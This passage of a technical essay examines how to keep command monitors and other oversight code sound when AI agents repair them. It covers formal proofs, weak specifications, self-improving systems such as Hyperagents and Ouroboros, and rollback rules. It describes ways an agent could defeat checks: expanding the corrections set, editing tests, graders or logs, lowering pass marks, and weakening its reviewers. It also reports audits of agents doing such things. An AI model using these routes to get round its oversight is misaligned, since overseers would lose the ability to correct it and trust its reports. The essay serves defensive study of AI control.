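To catch that patch, the team needs a no-loss specification. The new monitor must block everything the old one blocked, except for a listed set of agreed corrections:

*Old* ∖ *C* ⊆ *New*

*Old* and *New* are the sets of commands that the two versions block, *C* is the set of agreed corrections, and *Old* ∖ *C* means everything in *Old* that is not in *C*.

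Suppose for now that every command has exactly three words, as in `cp source destination`. The old monitor blocked any `cp` command that mentioned `prod.db`. The team agrees that blocking backups was a mistake, so it adds to *C* every `cp` command whose second word is `prod.db` and whose third word is something else.

The patch that never blocks fails, because its *New* is empty while `cp empty.db prod.db` is in *Old* and not in *C*.

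The narrow fix, which blocks a copy if its third word is `prod.db`, passes. Every three-word command that the old monitor blocked starts with `cp` and has `prod.db` as its second or third word. If `prod.db` is the third word, the narrow fix blocks the command. If it is only the second word, the command is in *C*. These are the only cases, so the proof covers an unlimited number of file names.

The proof fails without the three-word limit. The old monitor blocked `cp -f empty.db prod.db`, the narrow fix allows it, and it isn't in *C*. Running both versions on sample commands exposed the same fault, but only because someone had included a command with an option. Anyone trying to prove the narrow fix correct for all commands would have to consider this one. They would also have to consider `cp prod.db`, which crashes the narrow fix because it looks for a third word that isn't there.

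A small change makes the repair provable for commands of any length:

```
def allowed(command):
    words = command.split()
    if words[0] == "cp" and "prod.db" in words:
        return len(words) == 3 and words[2] != "prod.db"
    return True
```

| Version | No loss on three-word commands | No loss on any command | Allows Monday's backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor, unchanged | yes | yes | no |
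| Blocks everything | yes | yes | no |
| Never blocks | no | no | yes |
| Narrow fix | yes | no | yes |
| Narrow fix with the length check | yes | yes | yes |

The top two rows show why the team still needs its ordinary tests, since only the backup test rejects those versions.

### A valid proof and an empty database

Even the version in the last row would let an agent destroy the database. In a command shell, the symbol `>` sends a program's output to a file, and the shell empties that file before the program starts. The command `cp prod.db >prod.db` therefore wipes the database. It has three words, its second word is `prod.db`, and its third word, `>prod.db`, differs from `prod.db`. It therefore belongs to *C*, and the new monitor allows it, although the old one blocked it.

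The proof is still valid. The mistake is in *C*, which the team wrote while thinking of the third word as a file name. Requiring the third word to contain only letters, digits and dots would fix it.

Like a comparison by testing, the no-loss specification permits every gap in the old monitor, so the new version may still allow `mv empty.db prod.db`. A specification that no allowed command changes `prod.db` would cover both cases. Proving that the monitor meets it would require an exact description of what every command does to every file, which is far more work than comparing two short functions.

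### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, such proofs were impractical for most teams, even for small programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this has changed. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each library has small test programs for this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into specifications. Claude then proved, for 239 of the test programs, that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, cause a memory error or violate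 an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a safeguard). The core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

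The guarantees apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, have a fixed amount of memory, and run on a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V family of processors. A library could also have bugs in functions that its test programs never call. The method doesn't always succeed, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some targets that Claude could not prove.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program compiled for x86, the processor family much more common in PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects worked on compiled code, so their guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct.

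This progress would help with some of the failures in automatic repair. libtiff's overflow check prevented a memory error, so a patch that deleted the check would probably fail a no-crash proof. But while "never crashes" is a useful specification for almost any program, each permission check needs its own specification. It would be easy to prove that a command monitor that allows everything never crashes.

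### Proofs closer to oversight code

*Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain developer Category Labs, describes a proof about an acceptance check, which is closer to what a monitor needs. The company proved that any transaction its network accepts will be able to pay at least its processing fee when it runs. This took four person-weeks in July 2025, when coding agents were much less useful for such work. The proof covered a model of the design, so it could not rule out bugs in the code that implemented it.

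Agents can now write such models quickly. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into a language for proofs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing faults, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recount. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. In their view, the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. (They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with this.)

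A proof about the Python monitor would also depend on what Python does, and Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents translate the standard Python interpreter into the proof language Lean, one function at a time. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, have passed review by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

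Vaughan (2026), summarising a paper by Tobias Philipp on security software, reports that supervising a coding agent that worked with a proof tool cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

### Verified programs that guarantee almost nothing

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how little a "verified" label can mean in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach an "ensures" clause to a Dafny function, stating what must be true of its result. Without this clause, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the function eventually finishes, but not whether the answer is right.

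The researchers rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no ensures clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification.

These numbers don't show that the model was bad at writing specifications. The example in its prompt, copied from the earlier system, had no ensures clause, so the model had no instruction to write one. A clause can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The result does show that a count of accepted proofs can be misleading if no one reads what they prove.

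Even when a specification exists, it can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet that specification.

The VCG system requires every component to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures could come from faulty tests or tools, but weak specifications are a likely cause. Proofs were also hard to get on the second benchmark, where only 535 of 6,870 attempts succeeded from start to finish. These results come from Opus 4.7, which is several releases old, and newer models probably do better.

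People make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that a specification in a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen described a different function from the one in the official US standard. The error had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024. The library's build settings also made the proof tool assume that the code matched the specification instead of checking it, while a status file listed that part as verified. This account is one side of a public dispute between the two companies.

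Some ways to catch a weak specification take little effort. Before releasing 250 Dafny tasks, *AxDafny* (2026) tried to verify placeholder programs, and programs that always returned a constant or empty answer, against the specifications. None passed, although the constant-answer check could be applied to only 234 of the tasks. *AxDafny* also used a language model to compare the specifications with the original problems, and corrected the 14 mismatches the model flagged.

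For the command monitor, the matching placeholder is a function that always returns `True`. If a proof tool accepts it, the specification doesn't protect the database at all. The tool accepts this placeholder under the no-bypass specification alone but rejects it under the no-loss specification.

The team could also test the specification itself on commands with known answers. Post2Exe, a check that Vempaty and colleagues recommend, does this by turning an ensures clause into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers. If the team labeled `cp prod.db >prod.db` as harmful, a check like this would show that *C* permits it. But someone has to think of the command first, so the specification depends on tests.

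### If the agent can edit the specification

An agent that can change the specification can get a bad repair accepted with a valid proof. If it adds every command to *C*, then *Old* ∖ *C* is empty and a monitor that never blocks anything passes. It could also replace the stored copy of the old monitor with a weaker one, or add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof.

Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, treats this as a risk. Its process requires people to review the specification and the translation of the code into Lean. A separate tool then checks that the agent has proved the intended theorem and not an altered one, partly to guard against reward hacking.

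Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* offers some reassuring evidence about how agents behave. The company reports that it never caught Claude adding hidden axioms or taking other shortcuts. When a mistake in the trusted definitions weakened one theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version, though the weaker one would have been easier. But this was one project, and Succinct could report only what it noticed. It found most of the problems in its specifications after building a tool that made the specifications easier to review.

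A semantic anchor has a similar weakness if an agent can lower its priority. But a change to *C* is easier to review, because *C* is short and reviewers can read directly from it which commands the monitor will stop blocking.

### When nobody can define "harmful"

The no-loss specification works for the command monitor because the monitor's rules define exactly which commands it blocks. A language model used as a monitor has no such definition, and developers use a language model partly because they can't list every dangerous action in advance. The same model may also block a command once and allow it the next time, so *Old* isn't a fixed set.

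The team can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. The no-bypass specification applies unchanged, since it doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its decision. The team could also prove that the program logs every decision and treats a garbled answer as a refusal.

Fixed rules can guarantee a minimum level of protection. If a command runs only when both a short list of rules and the model allow it, every command the rules block stays blocked, whatever the model does. An update could still make the model miss commands it used to block, and no similar guarantee covers the subtler dangers the model was there to catch.

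### The Gödel machine

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more ambitious use of proofs in 2003. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after this design but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

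Such a machine never accepts a change that lowers its expected utility, as long as its assumptions about the world are right. That doesn't guarantee that it would keep a monitor. If utility counted only finished tasks and the monitor slowed the work down, the machine could prove that removing the monitor was an improvement.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate that relies on a fixed proof system rejects infinitely many changes that really are better. Showing that a new program is better can require showing that the old one fails, and a program may fail by running forever. Waiting can't confirm that a program will never finish. A proof sometimes can, but no fixed proof system covers every case.

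### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

Moser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no automatic gate guaranteed to reach a decision can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

The proof imagines such a gate, *V*, and builds a program that defeats it. Say a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program *p* scores 0. The proposed replacement *q* runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate's decision implies:

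*q*(0) = 0 if *V* accepts *q*

*q*(0) = 1 if *V* rejects *q*

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Either way the gate is wrong. (A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics is not new. For a gate that judges one change at a time, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any nontrivial question about what programs do. They also show that adding randomness to the gate's decisions doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

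An exact gate is possible if it measures only what a program does within a time limit and considers a limited number of candidates. The self-referring program then fails because it can't finish running the gate within the limit. But the gate is exact only about this time-limited score. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the gate to count any of them. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the gate's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

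A no-loss proof avoids this drift if the team compares every repair with the same original monitor, because protection then shrinks only if someone adds to *C*.

### What the impossibility result leaves possible

The result applies to a gate that must judge every possible program without ever accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. A team repairing a monitor can tolerate rejecting some good repairs, so it can reject any repair that lacks a valid proof. An over-cautious monitor then stays in place until someone finds a repair that can be proved, and the agent can often help by writing simpler code. In the example, the length check made an unprovable repair provable.

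Particular programs can also be much easier to judge than programs in general. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it can crash, but Claude proved that 239 specific programs could not crash, within the stated limits.

A team can also restrict how its monitor is written. If the rules only compare words with a fixed list and contain no loops, a computer can settle the no-loss question. In the three-word example, each word is either `cp`, `prod.db` or something else, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 kinds of command. The old monitor blocks five of these. Two of the five are in *C*, and the narrow fix blocks the other three. Checking all 27 kinds proves the result for every three-word command, but people still have to review *C*, because one of the two kinds it permits includes `cp prod.db >prod.db`.

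## What should the repairing AI be unable to change, and what should run when a repair fails?

A valid proof protects a monitor only if the agent can't rewrite the specification, and tests have a similar weakness. Every validation method compares a repair with a reference that is supposed to stay fixed. If the agent can change the reference, it can get a bad repair accepted.

| If the agent can edit | It can get a bad repair accepted by |
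|---|---|
| The tests | deleting the only test that requires a block |
| The test runner | making it report success whatever happens |
| The specification | adding every command to the agreed corrections |
| The logs | removing the entries that a detector looks for |
| The acceptance rule | lowering the pass mark |

Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents often weakened tests, hid error codes or edited scoring scripts when they had write access to them. Another audit found that agents in commercial coding tools could delete their own logs. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. They recommend keeping all tests and grading scripts in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, and using logs that accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. A modified harness should also never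 be able to give itself more access than the previous version had.

An agent can still edit checks that help it work, as long as a different check determines whether the work counts. In Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment, an AI optimiser rewrote the check that an agent had to pass before it could stop. The new check required a successful test run after the last edit, unless that edit was made on the agent's final turn. Because of this exception, a stronger model finished one of 20 tasks with an untested edit. The exception couldn't directly raise the agent's score, because the grader was outside the harness.

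Access to the acceptance rule is especially risky because the damage may come later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a test describes a system only at the moment of testing, and that an agent that controls which of its edits are kept can keep passing today's tests while becoming harder to correct. Suppose an edit to the command monitor's gate lowers the share of harmful commands that a repaired monitor must block from 100% to 95%. The current monitor still blocks them all, so no test fails, but the next repair can miss one in 20 and still pass. Their argument is mainly theoretical and concerns systems that change how they learn, but the same problem can arise in ordinary code.

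### Where two real systems draw the line

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original system, a fixed program read each agent's results and suggested improvements. In the new one, the agent can also rewrite the part that suggests improvements. It can change its prompts, tools, memory, logging and control flow. It can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents have descendants.

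These limits left plenty of room for improvement. On a task that involved predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. (The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain was easy.)

The researchers also let the agents rewrite the selection rule, starting from one that chose at random. The average score on two tasks was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 with the agents' own rule and 0.53 with a rule written by people. Each was run only five times, so these differences could be due to chance, and there is no sign yet that handing the rule over to the agents improves results. The researchers still regard the fixed parts as a limitation and want later versions to change more of them, including the evaluation.

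The agent can edit its own logging. The researchers sensibly kept separate records of its tool calls, code changes and results. Basing a detector on the agent's log instead would repeat the mistake that let agent 114 get a perfect score.

Ouroboros is a coding agent that rewrites its own code while people are using it. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports on one copy, called Hope. By 6 August 2026, Hope had run for 161 days, talked with about 3,600 people and saved 1,085 changes to itself.

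A separate supervisor starts and stops Hope and handles the emergency stop command before it reaches the agent. A spending limit is also outside the agent. The owner of an Ouroboros agent chooses how much of its own code it may edit. In "light" mode it can't edit any of it, and in "advanced" mode it can edit everything except the protected files that govern it. In "pro" mode it can edit those too, if the change passes review.

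A panel of language models reviews each change. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change before and after the review and cancels the change if the two differ, so the agent can't get approval for one edit and save another. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of Hope's attempts, but that rate doesn't show how many bad changes got through or how many good ones the panel stopped.

The review code is in the repository that the agent edits. In pro mode, an edit that weakened the reviewers would apparently go to those same reviewers for approval, and if they missed the problem, every later change would face a weaker review. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

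| | Hyperagents | Ouroboros | Proposal by Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges a change | Fixed evaluator | AI reviewers, with review code in the editable repository | Read-only grader outside the sandbox |
| Logs | Agent can edit its own, and researchers keep others | Version history and review records | Add-only logs outside the sandbox |
| Limits on the agent | Fixed containers with restricted network access | Outside spending limit and stop command | Never more access than the previous version had |

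Hyperagents comes closer to the proposal, but it is a research system that runs for a limited number of rounds on predefined tasks. Hope is in continuous use, and its developers can't write a test for everything people might ask it to do, so some form of review is hard to avoid.

### Someone still has to repair the fixed part

The main objection to a strict boundary is that oversight code has bugs too. If the agent can't change a monitor and nobody else has time to fix it, its faults will stay. People may also be tempted to switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

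Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model. The agent found the cause and rewrote the code that selects what to review. The new version stays within a size limit and prioritizes files that are closely connected to the rest of the program. If Hope had not been allowed to change the selection code, the reviews would have kept failing until a person fixed it. But the repair also determines what later reviews cover. A permission check that only one other file uses could rank low and be left out. The researchers did not observe such an omission, but a test that only checked whether the review finished would not detect one.

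A reasonable compromise is to let the agent write the repair but not approve it. The agent would repair a copy of the command monitor, and a separate machine would run the tests and compare the old and new monitors. A person would have to approve any command that the new monitor allows and the old one blocked. An account that the agent can't use would then install the repair.

The code on that separate machine will also have bugs, so this doesn't remove the problem completely. *Hyperagents* points out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. The practical aim is to change the fixed part rarely and keep it small enough for people to maintain.

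### How well people and models review AI changes

This compromise relies on the reviewer, and the evidence about human reviewers is not very encouraging. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies showing that many pull requests written by agents get no human review, and that people often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code. When people do review AI-written code, they go through more rounds than for human-written code, so some of them are being careful.

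Reviewers also miss security problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* found that maintainers often merged AI-written security patches with recurring weaknesses, while rejecting others for minor issues. One recurring weakness was path traversal, the fault that let an agent reach `payroll.db` through the `build` folder. Maintainers may have noticed some flaws and accepted them, and the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would miss a weakened monitor.

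Time is probably part of the reason. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request. It also mentions a developer who submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years without one.

Shen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer could help. They gave 90 AI-written patches for Django to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. All had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter tests or the human fix. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

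More effort helped, but no setting caught much more than half of the wrong patches. Opus accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, while Haiku accepted 78% and 51%. False alarms were much rarer, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (about 9%). An AI reviewer with these error rates will rarely block a developer's correct repair but will let many bad ones through.

The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those patches, higher effort no longer showed a clear benefit. Shen also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers, though these results do little to promote it.

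AI review costs about nine cents per patch with Opus, so a team could use several reviewers. If two reviewers each missed 45% of bad patches, both would miss about 20% if their mistakes were independent, but 45% if they always missed the same patches. Two copies of one model would probably be closer to 45%, especially if that model also wrote the patch.

Reviewers may do better if they are asked "Should the monitor allow these four new kinds of command?" instead of "Is this patch correct?" The first question is narrower and easier to answer, and a person can answer it without reading the code. Neither study of AI-written patches tested this kind of review.

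### How old scores keep an unsafe version running

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues found that programs reusing earlier permission decisions could pass every test and then become unsafe when the rules changed.

Suppose a manager lends a permission to a deputy, who lends it to an agent. The agent's access token has a version number that changes if the deputy withdraws the permission. If the company withdraws the manager's permission instead, the agent should also lose access, but the token's version number stays the same. A program that checks only the version number will still treat the agent's access as valid.

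The shortcut looked attractive before the rules changed because it saved so much work. The experiment counted a full permission check as 12 units of work, looking up a version number as 1 and performing the action as 1. Ten identical requests would take 130 units with a full check each time, but only 32 if the program checked once and then relied on the version number.

The researchers wanted to know whether a self-improving system would drop such a program once better tests exposed the fault. They used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, two existing systems that each keep an archive of programs and their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the programs in 48 separate runs, called histories. The rules and tests changed together after the eighth edit.

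When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe program running in 22 of the 48 histories, even though the archive in each of those 22 also contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit had scored high under the old rules but scored zero under the new ones. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive, but the system kept choosing the one from the third edit until the experiment ended at edit 100.

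Retesting the archive under the new rules fixed this immediately. In the same history, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the model wrote any new code. The table shows the results for all 48 histories after 60 edits.

| Scores used to choose the program | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
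|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The original tests here include those added for the new rules. Programs in neither category took no unauthorised action but failed to complete permitted work. Separating them means a program can't earn full marks by refusing everything.

The system never used the independent tests to choose or improve a program, and they combined events in ways the original tests did not. They exposed three unsafe programs even after the retest. One stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the number, which made the old decision about request B look current too. Retesting can therefore show which programs fail a team's present tests, but it can't catch failures in cases those tests leave out.

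It also matters which program gets the retest. In a related experiment with 72 histories, 22 still ended with an unsafe program in use when only the program that the model would edit next was retested. Retesting the program that would run took about 23% more test runs, and no history ended with a program in use that was unsafe on the original tests.

A stored test result should therefore include the version of the rules that it applies to. If a company adds a second database that agents must not overwrite, a command monitor with a perfect score under the old rules has not been tested on protecting the new database. Every stored version of the monitor then needs a new test before the system can choose it again.

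### What should run when every repair fails

Rejecting a bad repair doesn't make the current program safe. In each round of these experiments, the system tested the current program and two proposed replacements, then ran the best one that passed. If all three failed, a common rule kept the current program running, even though the tests had just shown it was faulty.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with returning to the original program. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 14 of these 84 attempts, all three versions failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the original restored safety.

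In a longer experiment, the system was using an unsafe program on 346 occasions after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected all three versions and the system had kept the same faulty code. The problem can therefore last for many rounds once it starts, but these cases don't show how common it is, because all but one involved Qwen3 Coder and they came from only nine starting programs.

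| What runs if every version fails | Result in the experiments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The current, faulty version | Still unsafe in all 14 cases | The danger continues |
| The first version | Safe in all 14 cases | It may break the current rules |
| A stored version that passes current tests | All 288 final programs fully correct | There may not be one |
| Nothing (pause) | No unauthorised actions during the pause | No work gets done |

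The table's results come from different experiments, so they don't directly compare the four options. The first version did well partly because the researchers made sure it was correct. When they introduced a rule that every stored program violated, including the first, pausing was the only safe choice. The pause was short, since 23 of the 24 histories had a working repair after one round and the other had one after two.

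Restoring a version that passed the old tests is not enough, because it may fail under the new rules. When the researchers took the latest such program from each of 72 histories and tested it under the new rules, 20 were unsafe and another 15 had other faults. This may be a weakness in Ouroboros, which lets the system restore an earlier reviewed version without a new review. Skipping the review makes sense in an emergency, but the restored version should at least pass the current tests before it runs for long.

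When a repair fails, the best rule is probably to return to a stored version that passes current tests, and to pause if there isn't one. This rule still allowed useful improvement in the main experiment, where the final programs cost 43.5% less to run than the originals on average, not counting the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost was about 35% lower than the original program's.

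Restoring the command monitor's first version would protect `prod.db` but also block Monday's backup. A later version that passes the tests for both harmful and harmless commands would be better. If no version passes, the system should stop the agent's commands until someone repairs the monitor, because pausing only the monitor would let every command through.

The system also has to choose which code the model should edit next, which can differ from the code that runs. Starting from 42 faulty programs, three weaker models left 14 unsafe after six rounds when they kept editing the current code, but only one when they edited the original instead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired almost all the programs either way, so this choice matters less with better models. Even these models needed several rounds for some repairs, so the system needs something to run in the meantime.

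The researchers also tried a fixed guard that checked the user's consent or permission at the moment of each action. With it in place, no final program did anything unauthorised, but 35 of 288 still failed to complete permitted work. A guard like this can limit the harm from a bad repair, but it doesn't correct the repair.

### Limits of the experiments

The tasks were small, and the rule changes were artificial. All 22 unsafe programs in the main archive experiment came from GPT-5.6 Sol, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem in a separate test with Casbin, a real permission engine. In that test, old scores kept an unsafe program in 12 of 24 histories. Simulated airline and retail conversations showed no clear sign that repeated self-improvement made unauthorised actions more common.

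The models that edited the programs also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show what would happen if those models improved or learned to avoid the tests. Most importantly for oversight code, the researchers assumed the tests and permission rules were correct and kept them outside the editable program. In self-repair, the faulty program may be the monitor or grader meant to detect the fault. Retesting and rollback would then work only if a separate, trusted set of tests could show that the monitor or grader had failed.
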